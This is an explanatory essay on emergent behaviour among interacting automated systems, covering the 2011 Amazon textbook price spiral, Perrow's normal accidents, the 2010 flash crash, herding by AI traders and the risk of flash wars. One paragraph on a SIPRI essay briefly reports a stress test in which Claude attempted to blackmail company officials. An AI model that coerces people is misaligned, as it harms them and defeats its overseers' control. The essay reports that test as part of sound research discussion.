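# "Emergent behavior" in security writing: interacting automated systems, flash crashes and flash wars

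## Two meanings of "emergent behavior"

Emergent behavior is behavior of a whole that is hard to predict from its parts. Security analysts mostly use the phrase for what happens when separately built automated systems, often those of rivals, react to one another in ways nobody planned. Their standard example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, a very fast fall and recovery in American share prices in which automated trading played a part. They fear a "flash war", in which machines begin or escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, use "emergence" for an ability, goal or disposition that arises in one system during training without anyone having programmed it directly.

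In security writing, "emergent behavior" usually means an *interaction effect*, which arises between two or more systems and which none of them shows alone. In machine learning, it usually means *emergence within a model*, which takes only one system. A laboratory can test a single trained model for an unwelcome ability before releasing it, but even a thorough test of that model will not reveal an interaction effect, because the effect also depends on a system that someone else controls.

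### One word, two literatures

Both meanings come from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, flocks and economies, which have regularities that no single member has. The word is older than that field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Lewes first used it for the philosophical position in 1875, and interest revived in the 1970s with work on non-linear systems, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. In the general notion of emergence, a whole depends on its parts but has features and laws of its own. A tornado, for example, depends on the matter that composes it, but a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

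The machine-learning meaning has the same origin. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, the 2022 article by Wei and colleagues that popularized the term "emergent abilities" took its definition of emergence, a change in kind brought about by a change in quantity, from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues counted an ability as emergent if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021) had already used a broader definition, in which behavior is emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", whatever the size of the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti and colleagues (2025), includes harmful behavior such as deception.

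Some complexity scientists think this usage is too loose. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, concede that science has no single accepted definition, but hold that any claim of emergence must include a new, shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behavior. The equations of fluid flow, for example, predict the movement of water without tracking its molecules. Surprise or a sudden jump in a test score is not enough. They also separate "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple elements following simple rules produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system absorbs structure from a rich environment. A language model is a knowledge-in case because it learns from enormous quantities of text. Interaction effects do not fit neatly into either category, since the interacting systems may follow a few fixed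 rules or may themselves have learned their behavior.

Security writing emphasizes interaction. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen who wrote for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022, adopts a definition of emergent behavior as behavior that "arises out of the interactions between parts of a system" and is hard to extrapolate from those parts. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write about "system-level emergent risks" and build scenarios around a smart electricity grid and a social welfare system. But usage varies. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in a footnote to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that emergent behavior can come from an individual system as well as from a group.

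The two meanings are easy to confuse. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva explain emergence by comparing an ant colony with its ants, and warn of what AI agents might do when they interact in large numbers. They then list three cases in which researchers have already seen such unexpected properties. Two involve interaction: a pair of AI systems developed their own language, and a population of language models settled on shared social conventions without central coordination. The third is a stress test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attempted to blackmail company officials. That is evidence about one model's dispositions, but little evidence about what happens when many models interact. The two kinds of behavior also call for different remedies. The essay proposes neutral test environments in which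 models from different companies can interact, which is a sensible way to look for new languages and conventions but wasn't needed to discover the blackmail.

### The price loop of 2011

Two Amazon listings for the same book are a simple example of an interaction effect. In April 2011, two sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology textbook by Peter Lawrence. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose laboratory wanted a spare copy, watched the listings and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping.

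Eisen first thought the listing was a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, and by evening the more expensive copy was listed at $3,536,675.57. He worked out the two pricing rules by comparing the prices. The seller "profnath" set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, "bordeebook". Some hours later, bordeebook's program raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

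Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to offer it at slightly below the lowest competing price. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy. If so, it needed a margin to cover buying the book from another seller once an order came in, and it could hope that some buyers would pay extra because it had better customer feedback. Against a rival with a fixed price of $40, profnath's program would have set its price at $39.93 and bordeebook's at $50.82, and both prices would have stayed there.

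Set against each other, they formed a *feedback loop*, a chain in which a system's output returns, through other systems, as its own input. One full round multiplies the price by both factors:

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.2684

After *n* rounds, a starting price *p* therefore becomes *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. From $100, the price takes 39 rounds to pass $1 million but only 13 more to pass $23 million. The formula also closely fits the recorded prices. Eight rounds after Eisen's figure of $3,536,675.57, it gives a price within about $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which the book reached on April 18. Somebody evidently noticed the next day, when profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's.

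Eisen noted that an upward spiral needed only two sellers whose factors had a product greater than one. If the product is exactly one, the price stays the same, and if it is less than one, the price falls each round. The same arithmetic applies wherever each side responds in proportion to what the other has just done, as with prices, volumes of sell orders or numbers of attacks on a computer network. In real exchanges the factors vary from round to round. The exchange still grows while their product stays above one, but it eventually reaches some limit, such as one side running out of money or ammunition.

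The threshold can be very low. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by 0.17 percent, any markup by bordeebook above roughly 0.17 percent would have sent prices upward. The 27 percent it used only made them climb quickly. Neither seller could have found the problem by studying its own factor alone, because whether 1.270589 is dangerous depends on what it is multiplied by.

Both programs carried out their instructions correctly, and neither had learned anything or acquired a goal. As Eisen observed, they lacked a sanity check in the form of an upper limit on the price of a textbook. The episode is therefore a clear case of an interaction effect, with no emergence within a model. By the stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues, it might not count as emergent at all, because anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the spiral with simple arithmetic. But nobody involved knew both. In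 a contest between states, this ignorance is deliberate, because each side hides how its systems will react, with good reason.

In April 2015, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* compared the book prices to the 2010 crash and warned that weapons reacting to one another could create the same kind of feedback loop. The comparison applies the same arithmetic to weapons but omits that each round of book pricing took a day, which made the episode funny.

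### Complexity and coupling

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why some surprises stay funny while others turn into disasters. His answer, published in 1984 and included in the later edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999), rests on two properties of a system.

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for a system's parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or understand in time. It has little to do with technical sophistication. Perrow counts universities as complex systems but fighter plane production as linear, though far from simple, because the steps follow an order everyone can see. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are planned and visible, and only a few are dangerous.

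*Tight coupling* means that one event leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. In the tightly coupled systems Perrow describes, the process cannot be delayed, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must build in any buffers or substitutes from the start, because nobody will have the chance to improvise them. In a loosely coupled system, people can often recover from a failure using whatever is available.

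Three Mile Island had both properties. In Scharre's account, a seal in the water cooling system leaked on March 28, 1979, and the moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag for other equipment covered the indicator light that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the core, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then failed to close, and its indicator light also failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. The combination of these individually trivial faults melted part of the core.

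Perrow called such an event a *normal accident*, one to be expected sooner or later in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Such accidents need not happen often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once", he wrote. He meant that care and good training will not prevent them altogether, and in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he made this part of the definition, saying that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The company that ran Fukushima had admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Scharre, writing in 2016, still treats Fukushima as a normal accident. Perrow's narrower definition is more useful for judging responsibility, because a government that had read published warnings about how its weapons might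 interact, and fielded them without precautions, could not excuse the result as a normal accident.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) think Perrow is too pessimistic about interaction effects. Perrow argued that safety devices add complexity and so create new ways to fail, and that systems with catastrophic potential should perhaps not exist. They think he concluded this because he considered only one remedy, adding backup parts, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few connections and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow himself had cited air traffic control as a case where better organization reduced both complexity and coupling,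 and in 2012 he recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not spread. The two positions are therefore closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. But both remedies require someone with authority over the whole design, and rival sellers or rival armies have no such common designer.

The other objection is in a footnote. Perrow wrote about failures that combine, but Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when every component works as intended and the components interact unsafely. The price loop is an example. With that amendment, Perrow's scheme also explains why the loop did no damage. Neither seller foresaw the interaction, so there was some complexity, but the coupling was loose because a day passed between rounds, nobody was likely to buy a $23 million textbook, and a person could undo the increases by typing in a new price.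 If each round had taken a fraction of a second, there would have been almost no time to make that correction.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much time people have depends partly on the role their organization has given them. Scharre defines an *autonomous system* as one that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. This deliberately broad definition includes toasters, thermostats and aircraft autopilots. An autonomous machine can follow a single fixed rule, as the booksellers' programs did, or act on what it has learned.

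Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control over such machines:

| Position of the person | What happens | Scharre's term |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine stops after each task and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The machine carries on unless the person halts it | Supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The person cannot observe the machine and correct it in time | Fully autonomous |

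(The "loop" in these phrases is the cycle of decision and action inside one system, not a feedback loop between two.) The category depends on circumstances as much as on the machine. A household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but supervised if the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management*, describe a similar scale for weapons, in which humans have full control over semi-autonomous ones and partial control, including the power to override, over supervised ones.

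When a system acts quickly, a person who is on the loop according to the manual may in practice be out of the loop. A steering wheel in a self-driving car is useful to an attentive person at low speed. At highway speed in dense traffic, with a driver who is looking elsewhere, Scharre calls it "the illusion of control". He therefore measures danger by what he calls damage potential, which is how much harm a system could do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person corrects it. That depends on the hazard of the task and the length of the delay.

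A person in the loop does not guarantee a good outcome either. Operators often learn that a system is failing only after the first failure, so they can only limit the damage. Scharre also makes effective control depend on prediction as well as correction, so the operator must know roughly what the machine will do in its environment. If that environment includes another side's machines, the operator must predict their behavior too. The two booksellers were formally on the loop and could have halted their programs on any day, but they did not do so during more than a week of seven-figure prices.

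### Swarms, where the group behavior is wanted

Military writers also use "emergent" for behavior they hope to get, unlike the unwelcome behavior discussed so far. In a drone swarm, uncrewed vehicles coordinate among themselves instead of each taking orders from a pilot. Scharre described swarming in a 2014 report as cooperation among distributed elements that "gives rise to a coherent, intelligent whole" (quoted in The Nation, 2024). According to Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025), at least eleven states had announced research programs on military swarms by 2021.

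The idea comes from complexity science, particularly the study of insects. Ants find the shortest route to food although no single ant compares the routes. They lay scent as they walk, and those on the shorter path return sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants. This is a self-reinforcing feedback loop, like the one between the booksellers, but it produces a useful result. Military designers want groups of vehicles to work the same way, with each vehicle following simple rules and the group adapting to losses and surprises without central instructions.

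Trusilo argues that each drone in a swarm can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. If the drones are free to change roles and routes, an observer cannot tell what a given drone will do next, but the swarm is more likely to accomplish its task, partly because it is harder to defend against. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a set of coordinating drones from the manufacturer Halcon. Opponents can object that the individual drone no longer meets the standards of transparency and explainability that NATO and several defense ministries have adopted. Supporters can reply that the swarm performs better. Trusilo considers both positions valid, one for the individual drone and the other for the swarm, and concludes that rules for military AI that demand "predictability" must specify what has to be predictable.

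His distinction is a good one, although he supports it with reasoning and an example rather than measurements of a swarm in use. It also does not settle the legal question. Even if a swarm is reliable as a group, one drone may attack the wrong target, and the people beneath it have an interest in what that particular drone does.

Finabel's *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), a study of networked military AI, covers both emergent behavior that improves operations and emergent behavior that has unintended consequences. Hälterlein argues that the two are hard to separate because designers who copy a natural swarm get its riskiness along with its flexibility. Commanders lose the benefit of self-organization if they control every vehicle, but may lose the swarm if they control too little. He describes a resulting shift toward looser, less direct command.

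One important difference between a swarm and the booksellers is that a single designer writes the rules for all the drones. The designer can run those rules together thousands of times before deployment and discard any set that produces bad group behavior. The reliability Trusilo describes is of this kind, and applies only to one side's machines working together. It does not show how the swarm will behave when it meets a hostile swarm, which will react to it and follow rules the designer has never seen.

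## How the 2010 stock-market flash crash unfolded

On Thursday, May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and soon recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day until then. In this *flash crash*, real money changed hands at every step, and programs responded to one another in fractions of a second, whereas each round of the booksellers' price loop had taken a day.

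The main official account is a 104-page report published on September 30, 2010 by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline at length and adds its own analysis of confidential trading records. The two works are not independent, because the paper's four authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based their account of the trigger partly on an early version of the paper.

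### A program that sold 9 percent of the volume

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only electronically, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An E-mini is a bet on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. For every point its price rises, the buyer gains $50 and the seller loses $50, and no shares change hands. On May 6 one contract was worth roughly $55,000. Investors use E-minis to profit from a move in the whole share market or to insure against one. Because so many investors trade in this one market, the E-mini's price usually moves first and share prices follow.

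The exchange's computer keeps a list of waiting orders, some to buy below the current price and some to sell above it. A large seller uses up the best offers to buy and then has to accept worse ones. If many offers are waiting, the price hardly moves, and traders call the market liquid. On May 6 liquidity was shrinking well before the crash. The Greek debt crisis had led to violence in Athens the day before, and prices had been falling all day.

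At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a second paper with that title, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was completed. Tying sales to volume is a common way to limit the effect of a large order, since a busy market can usually absorb more, but it works badly when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts around.

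The five-minute volumes in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a paper by the exchange's owner, show roughly how the program's target grew:

| New York time | E-minis traded | 9 percent of an average minute's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |

The target more than tripled in ten minutes while the price was falling. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the regulators found that the program sent more sell orders in response to rising volume.

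Part of that volume may have come from the program's own sales. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. As a group they rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, so a firm that bought from the program soon had to sell. If the next buyer was another high-frequency trader, it soon resold the contract too. Each resale added to the volume, and the program then sold 9 percent of that added volume as well.

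A simple model shows how strong this feedback loop could be. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the original sale. Volume in minute *t* is then:

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

If nobody resells, *k* is 1 and volume settles about 10 percent above *B*. If *k* is 5, volume settles at 1.8 times *B*, and if *k* is 10, it settles at 10 times *B*. When *k* is above about 11, 0.09 × *k* is more than one, the same threshold as for the booksellers, and volume keeps growing.

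The published figures are not enough to determine the true value of *k*. Kirilenko and colleagues report that trading during the crash was 14 times the size of the sell program, but this ratio is weak evidence that the program caused the trading. If a program sells 9 percent of the volume, total volume is about eleven times its sales, even if those sales cause no resales.

### Fourteen seconds, then five

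The E-mini lost 5.1 percent between 2:32 and its lowest point at 2:45:28, almost all of it in the last three and a half minutes. High-frequency traders, who held just 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day, had bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes of the decline. Some of them then began to sell aggressively, often to other high-frequency traders. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

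Meanwhile, other buyers were disappearing, and by 2:45:28 the waiting orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. In *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech given a year later, CME Group's chief operating officer, Bryan Durkin, said the price fell 12.75 points in about the last 500 milliseconds of the decline, with the final 6 points lost in 5 milliseconds as stop orders for about 400 contracts were filled. Those contracts were worth only about $21 million. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a set level, so one such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next.

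CME had a safeguard against such a cascade. If stop orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, the system stopped completing trades for a few seconds but still let traders enter, change and cancel orders. This pause began at 2:45:28 and lasted five seconds. Trading resumed three-quarters of a point higher, and the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

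By then the fall had spread to shares. Arbitrage traders profit when effectively the same thing has two different prices. When E-minis became cheap, these traders bought them and sold either the corresponding shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their purchases supported the E-mini but moved the selling pressure to the share market.

Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. At 2:46:10 the New York Stock Exchange paused its automatic trading in the consulting firm Accenture, so orders went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent at 2:47:54 and was back above $39 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices were possible because of "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurdly low or high prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them.

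Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Many were small investors whose stop orders reached the market when there were almost no buyers. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were close to their earlier prices. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

### The dispute over the cause

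CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one customer's order. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program ran. The customer accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again.

Sales by investors who were reducing their holdings are a better measure of the order's relative size than total volume, which counts a contract again each time a high-frequency trader passes it on. Kirilenko and colleagues classify traders as fundamental sellers if they ended the day having sold much more than they bought. This group sold 94,101 contracts during the fall. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, or 37 percent of that total.

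CME's figure for the final minutes is harder to rebut. A program that follows the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume is rising quickly, so most of the selling at the worst moment came from others. The order could still have started the crash, but it cannot explain the plunge on its own. CME also had an interest in how the crash was explained, since it ran the market where the trouble began. Four days after the crash, it was already suggesting that the share exchanges' conflicting rules had caused it.

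Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They describe a routine tactic. When buyers are waiting for only 100 more contracts at a price of 1,000.00, for example, fast traders sell to them first and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the price falls, the fast traders buy back the contracts and together make $1,250. If it doesn't, they can usually get out at the original price. Slower market makers, firms that earn their living by standing ready to buy and sell, lose money as a result. The researchers argue that these firms respond by holding smaller positions, which leaves the market less able to absorb a big order.

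Trading records show high-frequency traders buying the last contracts available at a price just before it rose. In the three days before the crash, they made about 34 percent of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a waiting offer, but 58 percent of those that took the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On May 6 the second figure was only 39 percent, because other traders were using the tactic more. The evidence does not show that the tactic had driven market makers away. The researchers could not estimate its cost to market makers because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

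In 2015 the American government named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders just far enough above the market price to avoid being filled, and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders on May 6. The program modified them more than 81,000 times that day and sold only 81 contracts.

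Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

He admitted manipulating the market, but that does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that he did. They examined every E-mini order at millisecond resolution and found that imbalances among orders far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. The timing also suggests that he did not cause the crash, since he canceled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. By the CFTC's own account, he used the program on more than 400 trading days, only one of which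 was the day of the flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues cannot rule out an indirect effect, however, because some trading programs might have been watching for such imbalances and withdrawn from the market in response.

Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Normally, arbitrage connects a large seller to buyers elsewhere, because traders buy where the price is low and resell where it is higher. Menkveld (2017), who studied the crash with Yueshen, argues that when this connection fails, "a large seller only meets local buyers", and there may be too few of them. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the researchers report that prices on different exchanges stopped lining up just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were also the first to crash. In the abstract of their paper, *The Flash Crash*, they describe the evidence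 as suggestive. A breakdown in arbitrage could cause prices to fall, but traders may also stop arbitrage because prices have become too unstable to trust.

The recovery also has competing explanations. CME credits its five-second trading pause, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades became increasingly late as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. They suggest that traders may have stayed away because they could not trust the data, and returned when they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and it does not rule out a role for the pause.

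### How much the algorithms explain

Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit", and the evidence since then has mostly supported him. People decided to sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit on a day when investors were already nervous about Greece. Stub quotes and inconsistent exchange rules explain the one-cent trades. Both the decision to sell and the one-cent trades can be explained without a theory about machines reacting to machines.

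The theory does help to explain the minutes before 2:45:28. No program is known to have malfunctioned, and CME found no erroneous E-mini trades. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, a reader could not pick out the day of the crash from charts of high-frequency traders' holdings for May 3 to 6 without seeing dates or prices. As usual, the firms kept their positions small and got rid of contracts quickly. This behavior had a different result during the crash because a very large seller was active and other buyers had left. This is good evidence for an interaction effect, and the crash in those minutes was the kind of accident that Dulac and colleagues described, in which every component works as intended.

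But a market can crash without algorithms. Economists have modeled crashes in which a large sell order overwhelms the few firms willing to hold the risk, and Kirilenko and colleagues draw on such a model. Market stress alone does not produce a flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6, 2010, with August 9, 2011, another tense day, when CME handled its highest volume of electronic messages to date. Prices followed a similar path during the same afternoon hour on both days, except for the sudden plunge and rebound in 2010.

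The most likely explanation is that an unusually large sell order reached a market with too few buyers, and automated trading then made prices fall faster and further. It is impossible to say more exactly how much the automated trading contributed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the programs that were running and cannot rerun the day without one of them, so they have to infer from the trades which program was reacting to which.

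### Later flash events and AI traders

Markets have had other flash events since. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. The British pound had a flash crash on October 7, 2016. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, described it as part of an apparent series of flash events, some in markets whose size had once protected them.

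The 2013 case differs from the usual account, in which algorithms set each other off, because traders who see the same false headline can all sell at once without reacting to one another. The same can happen when firms use similar software. In *mutual reaction*, one program sells because another has sold, and only this is an interaction effect in the strict sense. In *shared design*, both programs sell because they have the same model, training data or instructions, and each would have sold without the other.

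According to an article in the science magazine Nautilus, the 2010 crash happened because the firms buying from Waddell & Reed generally used similar algorithms and so pushed prices in the same direction. This is possible but hard to verify, because the programs are secret. It also only partly fits the 14 seconds of "hot potato" trading, when high-frequency traders sold contracts to each other, since each of those sales also had a high-frequency trader buying. The firms did clearly share a reluctance to hold contracts for long.

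Recent concern about AI in markets is mostly about trading systems that share a design. The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Researchers have since used large language models to test parts of this concern.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced the algorithmic traders in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. The models tended to make the same "non-corrective" trades, which do not move a wrong price back toward the right one. Such mistakes largely cancel out as the number of traders grows if the traders make them independently, but not if they all make the same ones. More capable models made more similar mistakes, so a firm could improve its own trading by adopting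 a better model and still make the market less stable.

A figure in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives an idea of how strong such similarity can be. Among the measurements it lists is one of ten AI forecasters in a prediction market, who were together worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula for *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

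Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones when the correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters are equivalent to only about 1.5. The same paper cites evidence that eight language models' stock-price predictions move together, and that trading agents act more alike when given the same prompt. Firms that buy models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than they expect, particularly if they also write similar instructions.

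Not all AI trading is uniform. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied fourteen leading models trading in a simulated auction. The models reproduced patterns familiar from human investors, and trading volume was higher when they disagreed more. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than people do, and the researchers could change how they reasoned by changing the prompt. The study is more informative about bubbles than about flash crashes, because this kind of auction collects orders and settles them together, so nobody gains by being a few milliseconds faster.

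*Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of the field, calls AI flash crashes "mechanistically plausible". This is a fair description, since the evidence still comes largely from simulations. The review's scenario combines both mechanisms, shared design and mutual reaction. Agents built on similar models receive similar signals and buy the same assets. When the price falls, they reach their sell thresholds together, and each sale pushes the price lower for the rest.

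In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was using simulations and scenario analysis to study AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Its tests will focus on "herding" that could worsen a sell-off. A regulator can look for shared design fairly easily by giving several models the same news separately and comparing their decisions. To study how the models react to one another, it has to let them trade in a simulated market where the other buyers can leave as suddenly as they did in 2010.

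## How rival military systems could escalate faster than people can stop them

In a flash war, automated military systems would react to each other in a feedback loop like the one in the 2010 crash, but the two sides would want to harm each other and nobody could halt the fighting the way an exchange can suspend trading. No such war has happened, so the argument rests on analogy and on reasoning about how weapons work. That reasoning is fairly strong for attacks on computer networks and much weaker for ships and missiles.

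### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest uses of "flash war" in this sense appear to be in two essays that Defense One, an American defense news site, published in the same week of April 2015. One, by Alexander Velez-Green (2015), compared autonomous weapons to the Amazon booksellers and described a scenario in which the weapons' reactions to one another turn a single engagement into a war that nobody chose. Velez-Green was a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in the warfare program that Scharre was directing by early 2016.

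The other essay, Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), used "flash war" more loosely. It is mainly about faults and hackers that could make many of an army's weapons fail together, each attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Such a failure could kill civilians or friendly troops and, at worst, set off a "flash war", but the failure itself doesn't require any reaction from a rival's machines. Within days of its first appearance, the phrase was used both for automated systems interacting and for weapons malfunctioning on a large scale.

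The fear predates the phrase. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from around 2012 on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned of "the ignition of violence by the unanticipated interactions of proliferating systems". Its author thought that keeping such systems stable would be a difficult engineering problem for teams from different nations working against each other.

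In *Army of None* (2018), a talk about his book of that name, Scharre said a flash war between physical machines is "probably not that plausible", but he saw one in cyberspace as more plausible. Four months later, he opened his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) with a warning about battlefields in general. He was still using the phrase "flash war" in a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

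In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Peter Eckersley made the same argument under the heading "Automation of Escalation Pathways". He considered this the greatest of the four dangers of military AI he listed, because the interactions between opposing systems would be too complex to model. As precedents, he cited the flash crash and a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, wrote in the 1980s and that disabled much of the early internet. He also cited Mirai, malicious software that in 2016 took over cameras and home routers and used them to knock services such as PayPal offline for about two hours at a time.

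Only the crash really supports his point. The Morris worm and Mirai did their damage by spreading and flooding a target with traffic, and neither involved rival systems reacting to each other. Eckersley's remark about recovery is more useful. People can generally restore a market or a network after a cascade of failures, but they may not be able to recover from a cascade in systems that select targets and fire.

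### What rivalry adds to a normal accident

Perrow's normal accidents happen in complex, tightly coupled systems. Scharre's 2016 report adds that weapons must also work against opponents who are trying to make them fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely.

Trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, and armies have even better reasons to hide theirs. Anyone who can predict how a system reacts can manipulate it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". For example, if a drone always turns toward the nearest radar signal, an enemy can lead it away with a decoy. Secrecy protects against such tricks, but it also keeps the other side from learning which of its own moves would set off an attack, which makes it easier to provoke one by accident.

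Opponents can also feed each other false information by breaking into a system or sending it fake signals, which Scharre calls spoofing, a word traders use for fake orders. Markings on an object can fool software that learns to recognize images. In Eckersley's example, they made such software classify a turtle as a rifle. Asking the rival whether an alarm is genuine does not help much, because a country that had really launched an attack would deny it.

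Finally, war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", as Scharre writes. In 2010 the Chicago exchange could pause E-mini trading for every program at once, and exchanges could cancel trades afterward. In war, each army has to build its own fail-safe measures, which can stop only its own systems.

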